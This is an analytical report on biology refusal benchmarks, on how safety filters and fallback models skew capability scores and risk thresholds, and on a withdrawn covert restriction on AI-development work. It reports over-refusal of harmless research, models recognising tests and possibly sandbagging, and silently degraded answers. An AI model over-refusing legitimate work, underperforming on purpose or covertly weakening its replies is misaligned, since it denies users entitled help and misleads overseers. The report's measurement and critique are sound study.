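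Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter than the two versions before it but not more discerning. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, with J at 0.671 and 0.667, but J fell by about 65% to 0.234 for Opus 4.7. Based on the majority result of five attempts at each request, Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Twenty-one of the 23 concerned harmless human proteins. Weidener and colleagues call this a calibration regression and not a safety improvement. However, the older versions already refused every high-risk request, so the benchmark could not have shown an improvement on those requests.

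J also depends on the assumption that a model should refuse the high-risk requests, which is debatable. Scientists who want to detect a toxin or treat poisoning may need a protein that binds to it, and helping them lowers a model's J. The researchers therefore wrote 15 further requests that explicitly aimed at harm and had no medical or defensive purpose. If these replace the high-risk requests in the formula, J for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from 0.132 to 0.922, while GPT-5.4 Mini drops from 0.379 to 0.064. Grok 4.20 still comes first, at 0.970. Gemini mostly refused requests with an openly harmful purpose but helped with research on dangerous targets. Whether that is a fault depends on who developers think should be able to use a public model for such research.

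### Models that hedge but help

A count of refusals leaves out partial answers, which Weidener and colleagues counted separately. They defined these as replies that address the task but omit substantial parts of it and add caveats. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the high-risk requests and gave partial answers to at least 10% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial answers 64.3% of the time. DeepSeek R1 never strictly refused a high-risk request, but 36.2% of its answers were partial.

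The judges found a safety-related reason in 32.4% of the nine models' 540 partial answers. In the rest, the model may have left something out from caution without saying so, or because it didn't know it. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases because the judges saw only the replies. They also didn't assess whether the information provided was useful. A complete set of instructions with a warning and harmless background information could both count as partial answers, though the instructions would be much more worrying.

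### Provider blocks and model refusals

A model's provider was the best predictor of refusals in RefusalBench. After adjustment for task and risk level, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 77.6, when allowing for similarities between replies from the same model). Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, and not necessarily to the models themselves.

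Their main reason is that Anthropic's refusals were very uniform. The judges classified 99.8% of them as citing safety policy. Changing the general instructions also had little effect. In a follow-up with 36 of the requests and four alternative instructions, the refusal rate for Claude Opus 4.7 stayed between 94.4% and 100%. Amazon's Nova Pro went from 0% to 86.7% when the instructions told it to refuse if in doubt. A filter outside the model would explain Anthropic's steadier results. However, the instructions did affect Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused 41.7% of the harmless requests under the original instructions and 61.7% when the instructions described the user as a qualified researcher.

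*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) measured provider blocks and model refusals separately. It tested 16 AI agents, each a different pairing of a model with software that lets the model read files and use tools. Each agent attempted every task three times.

Of the 107 tasks, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research. One, a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, resembles work on antivenoms. The other 46 are fictional requests that look ordinary but involve a biosecurity hazard that an agent can discover only by examining the attached data. Because journals had already published work like the routine tasks, Wintermute and colleagues treat a refusal of one as a sign that a model's safeguards are stricter than those of scientific publishing. They don't claim that an ideal agent would accept every routine task.

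The researchers identified provider blocks by the fixed messages or machine-readable codes that companies return when a filter intervenes. Another AI model classified the remaining transcripts by whether the agent itself had refused. In most configurations, provider blocks were more common than model refusals. OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused 4%.

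The 4% figure probably understates how cautious GPT-5.5 is, because the model could refuse only the tasks that got past the filter, and it refused about 7% of those. It might have refused many of the blocked tasks, but only a test without the filter could show this. The method also can't detect a covert restriction, which would return no message or code.

### Whether filters react to wording

Refusal rates in BioSecBench-Refusal ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often, which is the opposite of what a good safeguard would do. Wintermute and colleagues think this happens because the filters react mainly to the wording of a request. The routine tasks contain many terms that sound dangerous, such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the researchers wrote the concealed-hazard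 tasks to avoid obvious warning signs.

They also report that configurations refusing many routine tasks tended to refuse many concealed-hazard tasks. The correlation was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They take this as a sign that the surface text triggers both kinds of refusal.

The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion. It compares configurations rather than individual tasks, and it would also be high if some companies were stricter about all biology. A strict company's models would refuse more of both kinds of task than a lenient company's models, even if the strict company's filter analyzed each request in depth. The 16 configurations are also not independent, since many combine the same model with different software.

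The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence, because a filter that recognised the hazards should have blocked more of the concealed-hazard tasks. But the two sets differ in their subjects and data as well as their wording, and a filter that screens the request before the agent opens a file can assess little except wording. The researchers did not rewrite the same task in milder or more alarming language, which would have tested their explanation directly.

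RefusalBench comes closer to such a test, and its results count against the simplest version of the explanation. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless human protein, but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme from one. A filter that only looked for the names of dangerous organisms would not make this distinction. But a filter could still be reacting to words that describe the task, such as "design". The sample request for a high-risk target also labels it as a toxin on an official control list, which even a crude filter could detect. Weidener and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a filter based on keywords.

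Wintermute and colleagues also tested whether agents would do better if they thought about risk explicitly, by asking them to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed-hazard tasks, up from 13% when they were asked to do the tasks. The researchers consider this promising but call the estimates preliminary because filters had blocked so many of the requests.

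GPT-5.5's own refusals of legitimate, routine tasks also rose from 4% to 20% in one configuration, a larger increase than either model's gain in correctly rejecting concealed hazards. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because a correct rejection also had to name the right kind of risk. Even so, reasoning about risk may have made GPT-5.5 more cautious in general without making it much better at finding hazards.

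### Refusals and the risk in the answers

A model that rarely refuses isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to give a harmful answer. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined this by asking 32 models for toxin-like proteins. Specialised software checked whether each reply contained a protein that was biologically plausible and predicted to be toxic. The researchers measured functional risk as the share of replies that passed every check. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so the measure is a prediction, not evidence of actual harm.

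Refusal rates were almost unrelated to this risk. The rank correlation between them, which compares the order of the models on the two measures, was −0.05. A value of −1 would mean that models that refused more always posed less risk, and 0 would mean no relationship. For example, GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, but their measured risks were almost equal, at 24.1% and 24.4%.

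This overall figure combines two patterns. The five models that refused more than 90% of the requests all had a risk of 1.1% or less, so near-total refusal did reduce the risk. But among the other 27 models, those that refused more often tended to pose a higher risk, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

Quan and colleagues attribute the second pattern to differences in ability. More capable models refused more requests, but they also produced more plausible proteins when they complied. The researchers measured ability as the share of requests for which a model supplied a protein sequence of acceptable length. This share had a rank correlation of 0.82 with risk, and the correlation was about as high after they adjusted for refusals. Some of this relationship is built into the definitions, because a reply can count as risky only if it contains such a sequence. But the definitions don't fully determine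 risk, since models with similar ability scores could still differ widely in it.

Nine models refused at most 90% of the requests but had a risk below 5%, which the researchers attributed to limited ability. If developers made these models better at biology and changed nothing else, their risk could rise while their refusal rates stayed the same. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a model can answer well.

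### Judges, access routes and dates

Most of these measurements depend on AI judges, which can be badly wrong. In the follow-up to RefusalBench, one replacement judge gave the label "non-responsive" to 58.1% of the replies it read, although some were long technical answers. Counting such labels as refusals would have raised DeepSeek R1's apparent refusal rate without general instructions from 15.0% to 93.3%. The judges in the main test were more reliable. All three disagreed on only about 2% of replies, nearly always about the type of refusal rather than whether the model had refused.

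Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusal is defined. The methods section of *RefusalBench* counts open refusals and unresponsive replies, but its results count open refusals and deflections. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on high-risk requests was 42.1% under the definition used in the results, and would have been 31.0% under the one in the methods.

In an independent comparison, SecureBio's *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 biology questions, 398 that models should refuse for the general public and 144 that they should answer. A jury of AI models decided whether each reply contained the specific information requested, but not whether the information was correct, so a confident error counted as an answer. A reply that offered only general information counted as a refusal, even if the model was vague because it didn't know the answer. The refusal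 rates can therefore include some knowledge gaps.

BioTIER and RefusalBench give very different results for some models. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of the requests in RefusalBench, but fewer than 30% of the BioTIER questions that it should have refused. It answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless questions. GPT-5.5 answered a similar share of those, but refused 57.9% of the requests about harmless proteins in RefusalBench.

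The kind of request may explain part of this. RefusalBench contains requests for practical design work, while BioTIER's harmless questions are generally shorter and more conceptual. The service used to reach a model could matter too. Weidener and colleagues reached many of the models through OpenRouter and Amazon's Bedrock, which offer models from several companies, and counted requests blocked by a filter along the way as refusals. Kimi K2.6's extreme result may therefore reflect how the researchers reached it or what they asked more than the model itself. Researchers should test a model through the service they plan to use and on the kind of task they plan to give it.

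Refusal rates can also change within weeks. Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models on 2 July 2026, using the same questions and grading.

| Model | Hazardous questions refused in first test | Hazardous questions refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose above those of both Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5. None of its refusals in the first test came from a provider block, but nearly all of them did in July. Google had evidently changed the filtering around the model, so the increase is weak evidence of how readily the model itself answers. Any ranking from May 2026, including RefusalBench's, may no longer hold.

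Neither RefusalBench nor BioSecBench-Refusal included Claude Fable 5, whose classifier passes many biology questions to a weaker model. A test of such a system would have to record which model replied, since it could otherwise count the weaker model's answers as the main model's.

Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the results. *RefusalBench* was written entirely by staff of Applied Scientific Intelligence, and BioSecBench-Refusal has several contributors from LatchBio or American Wetware. Companies that use AI models for biology benefit if those models refuse less. This is a reason to check the researchers' interpretations, particularly the claim that a refusal was unnecessary, but it doesn't make their counts wrong. Weidener and colleagues published their main requests, code and results, so others can repeat the test. Wintermute and colleagues released only two example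 tasks and restrict access to the rest for biosecurity reasons, which makes their findings harder to check. SecureBio works to reduce biological risks, and several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development.

### Blocking harmless questions as a safety margin

Developers can reply that a high rate of over-refusal is intentional, as with the safety margin in Fable 5's biology classifier. If one dangerous answer could contribute to a pandemic, many needless refusals may be acceptable.

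Youden's J doesn't reflect this view, because it gives the same weight to both kinds of error. Suppose a developer thinks that answering one high-risk request is as bad as refusing five harmless ones, and so counts it as five errors. In 100 requests of each kind, Grok 4.20 would answer about 18 high-risk requests and refuse 3 harmless ones, for a weighted total of about 95 errors. Claude Opus 4.6 would answer no high-risk requests and refuse 33 harmless ones, for a total of 33. Opus 4.7, with a total of 77, would also do better than Grok, although its J is much lower.

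But harmless requests are far more common in real use. With 1,000 harmless requests for every high-risk one, Opus 4.6 would be the better choice only if answering a high-risk request were at least as bad as about 1,650 needless refusals. Some developers may well accept that tradeoff for the most dangerous questions, but it is harder to justify for the targets in RefusalBench, since many requests about them could have a legitimate purpose.

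Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both refused every high-risk request in RefusalBench, so these figures show no benefit from Opus 4.7's extra refusals. Those refusals could still be worthwhile if they stopped people who disguise their requests. RefusalBench did not test this, so developers who make that argument need to show their own evidence.

BioTIER suggests that safeguards may be able to improve without blocking much more harmless work. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous questions rose by 28 percentage points, the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two points. Stricter safeguards may block more harmless work. Every model that refused more than 90% of the hazardous questions also refused more than 10% of the harmless ones, mostly on topics close to the boundary. These models were all Anthropic's, so the pattern may reflect one company's choices rather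 than a limit that every developer would face.

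## How restrictions change capability scores and risk reports

Safety classifiers that block questions also affect scores on tests not designed to measure refusals. If a classifier blocks questions during a science exam, the tester has to decide how to mark the missing answers. For a heavily restricted model, that decision can change the score more than any real difference in ability.

### Three ways to score a restricted model

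Suppose a test has 100 questions and a filter blocks 40 of them. The model gets 54 of the other 60 right. A tester can ignore the blocked questions and report 90%, or count them as wrong and report 54%. If the product passes blocked questions to a weaker fallback model, which gets 32 of the 40 right, the tester can also report a combined score of 86%.

In the formulas below, *f* is the share of questions the model refuses, *a* is its accuracy on the questions it answers, and *b* is the fallback model's accuracy on the refused questions.

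| Scoring rule | Formula | Example | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions only | a | 90% | Deciding how far to trust an answer the model gives |
| Refusals count as wrong | (1 − f)a | 54% | Choosing a model for software that has no fallback |
| Fallback answers count | (1 − f)a + fb | 86% | Predicting how well an app with automatic fallback will do |

None of these scores measures how many of the 100 questions the main model could answer, because nobody has seen its answers to the blocked 40. If it would get a share *c* of those right, its full score would be (1 − f)a + fc. Testers can measure *c* only on a version of the model with its safeguards off. The full score matters most for judging danger, since a filter can fail and someone who stole a copy of the model could run it without one.

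Ignoring blocked questions also changes the test, so a model's score can rise even when its knowledge hasn't improved. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of 70 ordinary biology questions but only 30% of 30 difficult virology questions, for an overall score of 65%. If the developer adds a filter that blocks all the virology questions, the model's score on the questions it answers rises to 80%.

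### Claude Fable 5's test results

The rule for handling refusals can greatly change a model's score on *GPQA Diamond*, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Claude Fable 5 under two rules, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*. When Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the combined score was 93.18%, the second highest on Vals AI's list. When refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and came 94th.

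The difference, *fb*, is the fallback model's contribution. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 38 of the 93 points, or about two in five correct answers.

The number of questions Fable 5 refused can also be estimated roughly from the two scores. Opus 4.8 received only the questions Fable 5 refused and got 37.6% of the test right, so Fable 5 refused at least that share. Fable 5 itself got 55.6% of the test right, so it refused at most 44.4%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%, and Opus 4.8's accuracy on the refused questions was between 85% and 100%. This makes the ranking of 94th almost worthless as evidence about Fable 5's knowledge of science. The second-place ranking fairly describes the product with fallback, but not Fable 5 alone.

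Counting refusals as failures made little difference outside the restricted subjects. It lowered the score on the Vals Index, Vals AI's overall measure of economically useful work, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on biology and cybersecurity questions, Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100%. When *f* is that high, the score with refusals counted as wrong is close to zero, and the score with fallback is essentially Opus 4.8's. The few questions that Fable 5 did answer would be too small and unusual a sample to judge its ability in biology.

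Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Most of the fallback tasks were science questions. Fable 5 came first with 64.9, which the article describes as 3.5 percent higher than Opus 4.8. That puts Opus 4.8 at about 63, or 61 if the article means points. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the fallback tasks as on the rest, it contributed around five points to Fable 5's score. Without those points, Fable 5 would have scored about 60 and finished behind Opus 4.8. This estimate is rough because it gives every task equal weight, but it suggests that Fable 5 ranked first because of the older model's answers.

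Fallback is harder to score in long tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* tests whether models can complete long tasks with verifiable results. The system sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task, so both models may have contributed to the result. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took part. The tasks that triggered the filter may have been harder to begin with, so the switch may not account for the whole difference. On the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%.

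The published figures for *Agents' Last Exam* are also inconsistent. Fable 5 reportedly refused about 35% of the tasks, and its combined pass rate was 22.0%. If 35% of the tasks were diverted, the combined rate should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or about 21.0%. A rate of 22.0% implies that the filter diverted only about 15% of the tasks, and rounding can't explain the difference. The evaluators may have weighted tasks unequally, or counted refusals that they left out of the comparison. Without an explanation, the 35% figure is a poor guide to how often Fable 5's filter interrupts this kind of work.

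Testers could also miss a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log and not in the answer. Anyone who didn't search the logs would have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. Other evaluators withheld questions because Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because it would have had to hand over its private test questions.

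### Scores that change with the safeguards

A score measured with safeguards on can go out of date when the safeguards change, even if the model stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Suppose refusals on GPQA Diamond fell by the same proportion, from about 40% to 6%, and Fable 5 was right on 93% of the questions it answered. Its score with refusals counted as wrong would rise from 56% to about 87%. The real change could be quite different, because Anthropic's figure probably describes ordinary use and GPQA Diamond isn't only about biology.

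Anthropic has since loosened the filter again. Help Net Security reports that biology blocks fell by about 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in early testing in Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, part of any improvement in Fable 5.2's biology scores could come from fewer false positives.

Anthropic's own results can be misread for the same reason. The results table on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page has a column for Fable 5.2, but some of the scores in that column are from Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. One is 85.1% for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. Anthropic labels these scores clearly, but a hurried reader could expect the same performance from Fable 5.2, whose classifiers block most biology research.

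The table gives scores for both versions in only one row. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable 5.2's safeguards. If Fable 5.2's score includes fallback answers, the gap equals *f*(*c* − *b*), where *f* is the share of tasks blocked and *c* − *b* is the main model's advantage on them. A gap of 0.7 points could mean that the filter blocked very few tasks, or that the fallback model did nearly as well on them. A test made up mostly of virology would have a much larger *f*, so the small gap isn't evidence that the safeguards have little effect on a biologist's work.

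Restrictions also complicate comparisons over time. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several tests, from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers added safeguards that refuse risky tasks. In a hypothetical example, an older model answers everything and gets 60% right. Its successor refuses 30% of the tasks and gets 75% of the rest right, so it scores only 52.5% if refusals count as wrong.

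SecureBio argues that these refusals don't change the overall trend, because models are still improving on the biological tasks they answer. That is probably right, although a filter that removes the hardest tasks could account for some of the improvement. Tests without filters are better evidence. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters when SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and again for some of the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. A change in those filters therefore can't explain why Sol scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test and Astra about 61%.

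The distinction matters for SecureBio's main proposal, a system that would warn governments when a model makes a sudden jump in biological ability. If a developer introduced a stronger model and a stricter filter together, an index that counts refusals as wrong answers could stay flat or fall. Loosening a filter could set off a false alarm. The system would need scores from versions without safeguards, which only the developer can provide.

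### From a safeguards-off test to a threshold decision

To test a model without safeguards, a developer has to remove both the classifiers and the model's own refusals. The classifiers can be switched off, but removing the refusals is harder and may require an earlier copy of the model or further training to make it comply. Tests with only the classifiers off can produce very different results from tests with all safeguards removed. The updated version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested refused every request in one high-risk set even with the classifiers off.

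Developers must also decide how much reasoning to allow in tests. In its system card for the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for the vast majority of use. It runs capability tests at maximum effort to estimate the upper limit of what the model can do. Both choices are sensible, but a refusal rate measured at the lowest setting doesn't show how often the model would refuse while reasoning as hard as it did in the biology tests.

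Anthropic uses automated tests for each of its chemical and biological thresholds. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 lists two for CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons. One tests whether the model can analyse and design RNA sequences, and the other tests whether it can predict which protein shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will package DNA. Such tests are easy to repeat on each new model. But a model could do well on both and still be unable to replace a rare expert, so Anthropic also relies on people who work with the model and judge the results.

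Specialists used Mythos 5.2 in two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. According to the system card findings reproduced by thezvi, 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If the teams used all 16 hours, or two working days, Mythos 5.2 made them about 7.5 times as fast by that estimate.

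That estimate is much weaker evidence than a controlled trial because it depends on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken, and someone who has just used an impressive tool may guess too high. But the teams also reported significant problems with the software around the model, so better software might have produced better work.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only superficially relevant and exaggerated the novelty of small changes to existing work. These failings and the low feasibility scores support the decision that the model had not reached CB-2. A model that speeds up reading and calculation but misjudges which details matter is more like a fast assistant than a replacement for a leading scientist. thezvi accepts the decision but doubts that this method would reveal a sudden leap in ability before it happened.

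Anthropic's stated confidence in its CB-2 decisions has varied between models. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For the newer Mythos 5.1, it reported only "some uncertainty". Anthropic may have gathered better evidence, but it had also changed the definition of CB-2 in August 2026. The Mythos 5.1 card describes the threshold in terms of functionally replacing rare expert talent. Readers can't tell from the two phrases how much the evidence and the new definition each contributed to the change in confidence.

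OpenAI's High level requires less evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it treated the reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence, as it had done with ChatGPT agent. A year later, it gave the same classification to all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Models with the same label may therefore differ greatly in ability.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the harder decision was whether the model had reached Critical. The evidence included SecureBio's tests, Sequitur's simulated laboratory work, and the assessment of two pandemic experts, who found the model weak at combining biological concepts creatively. Their findings support the decision not to classify the model as Critical in biology. The simulation is harder to use because OpenAI had set no threshold for it.

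In practice, the lower and upper thresholds have different burdens of proof. Anthropic added its first strong protections when it could no longer rule out that a model had reached CB-1, but it classified Mythos 5.1 as below CB-2 despite some uncertainty. If it had required equally strong reassurance at both thresholds, it might have treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-2. There is a case for the difference, since false alarms at the upper threshold could have serious downsides and Mythos 5.1 was already available only to vetted users. But it means that "below CB-2" is a judgement about what is likely, with a smaller safety margin than many readers may assume.

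### What outsiders cannot check

Outside researchers who reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably had not reached CB-2, but objected to how much the decision depended on a few people. By their count, Anthropic's exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. If one in four qualified chemists could get dangerous help from the model, three chosen at random would all fail about 42% of the time. The exercise for Mythos 5.2 was larger, with 16 participants in each scenario, but its scores still depended on graders' judgement.

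The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model's ability in the RNA test. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and the researchers' time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. Cost is a questionable way to compare them, because a model may get more done with $50 than a person can. Publishing scores at several budgets, as the reviewers recommended, would be more informative because it would show whether the model's score rises with a larger budget.

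Their strongest objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to assess other risks. An assessor with access to the unpublished data could check whether the experts' comments support the company's summary, which is all that readers of the system card have. Help Net Security reported that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, but it didn't say whether any of them examined biology.

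SecureBio complains more broadly that outside testers' access differs from one developer to another, that companies often choose what the testers examine, and that no rule requires companies to act on the findings. It wants the American government to require independent biological tests of any model the government buys or uses, and to offer some protection from lawsuits to developers that submit their models and fix the problems found. SecureBio carries out such tests, so it could benefit from this proposal. But its complaint fits the Mythos 5.1 case, in which Anthropic decided which risks outsiders would examine.

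Better reporting would solve part of the problem without giving anyone access to a model. Under STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, developers should disclose how each chemical or biological benchmark relates to a real threat, which version of the model they tested and with what safeguards, how they marked the answers, and how human experts performed. They should also state what results would have led them to a different conclusion, which thezvi found missing from the decision on Mythos 5.2.

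Developers could publish most of these details without revealing anything hazardous. Readers could then tell which of the three scoring rules a developer had used and whether two scores were comparable. But STREAM's first version covers benchmarks, while the decisions on CB-2 depend heavily on exercises with experts. A full account of those exercises might have to describe the plans the experts produced, which would be much harder to publish safely.

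### Deliberate underperformance

System cards from both companies indicate that leading models sometimes recognise tests, and that some may be able to underperform on purpose undetected. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use is harder to predict because the model often suspects it is being tested, but still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It based this rating on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside tests and research into the model's internal states.

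In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its precautions would probably prevent catastrophic harm from sandbagging spread across many tasks. The limitations it listed for this argument included the possibility that the models had stronger covert capabilities, or were aware of tests more often, than it believed. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that awareness of tests limits what its alignment evaluations of GPT-6 Astra can establish. It responded to the risk of misaligned behaviour partly by monitoring all of the released model's tool use.

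These conclusions mostly concern whether a model behaves safely, not whether its biology scores are accurate. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. A model might behave more safely during a test, making it look safer than it is, or answer biology questions less well, making it look less capable. Developers could look for the second effect by putting the same biology questions in both ordinary-looking work and an obvious exam, then comparing the scores.

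## Cases of announced and unannounced restrictions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a visible restriction on biology and a hidden one on building advanced language models. Anthropic explicitly contrasted the hidden restriction with the biology one, which it meant users to see.

### The restrictions at launch

In its launch post, Anthropic described new classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, and Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. That figure includes programmers and office workers who never mention biology, so it is a poor guide to how often a biologist would be switched. Anthropic warned in the same post that Fable 5 would pass most biology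 and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it widened the restrictions because it was worried about well-resourced groups using its models for highly risky research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

An exercise in the Anthropic system card gives some support to the second reason. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. But all six teams used the model, so the exercise doesn't show how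 large that advantage would have been without it.

Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log, so its users could miss a restriction that Anthropic had announced. Anthropic's later help page lists Claude Code among the products where switching works in the standard way, with a notice and a label.

### The covert restriction on AI development

The launch post did not list AI development among the subjects the classifiers covered. Anthropic disclosed the restriction on AI development in the 319-page system card and replaced the passage two days later. Matching copies of the original wording survive in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and AI researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

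According to these copies, the measure applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train a large model or designing AI chips. Anthropic said it did this because recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a technical barrier against those most willing to break the terms. In the revised card, Anthropic adds that it doesn't want to speed up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards.

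The safeguards would limit Fable 5's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", rather than switch to another model. Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model reads it. A steering vector is a list of numbers that engineers add to the model's internal states to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of parameters, which could make a model worse at one subject without much effect on others. With any of these methods, the user would still get a fluent reply.

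thezvi also reproduces an assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests" while the measure was active. This is hard to square with the measure's purpose. A customer who asks for efficient training code and receives deliberately inefficient code has had a polite answer but not a helpful one.

Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so a few customers might have noticed a large effect. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. AI companies probably send far more requests than the average customer, however, and if the affected organisations sent 1% of traffic, the weakened share would be 3%.

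According to the revised Anthropic card, early prototypes of the measure caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic treated as possible signs of distress in the model. Anthropic reports that the launched version did not increase such signs. To a user, a reasoning failure induced by a developer looks the same as an ordinary one. The prototypes therefore show that a developer can produce what looks like a knowledge gap, and that doing so without obvious side effects takes some work.

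### Objections and reversal

Critics found the passage within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) reports several of their objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert found it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

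Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that under the measure Claude would refuse to help with AI for cancer and become "a bit dumb" about the AI part of a project on Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's examples of restricted work were large training systems and chip design, so a small medical project would probably not have been affected if the classifier worked as intended. But without a notice, the researchers could not have known whether the measure had affected their work.

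Willison, a software developer, disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its replies to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. He believed Anthropic had not announced silent interventions of this kind before.

On 10 June, the day after the release, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Anthropic announced on its account for developers that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. On 11 June, Anthropic published the revised system card with a note of the change.

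The reversal addressed the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Howard's objection therefore still applies, since outsiders cannot use Fable 5 for some of the AI research that Anthropic's staff can do with the underlying model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, defends the restriction. It argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons, whether commercial or safety-related, to keep others from using its model to build competing ones, and that the serious mistake was hiding the restriction.

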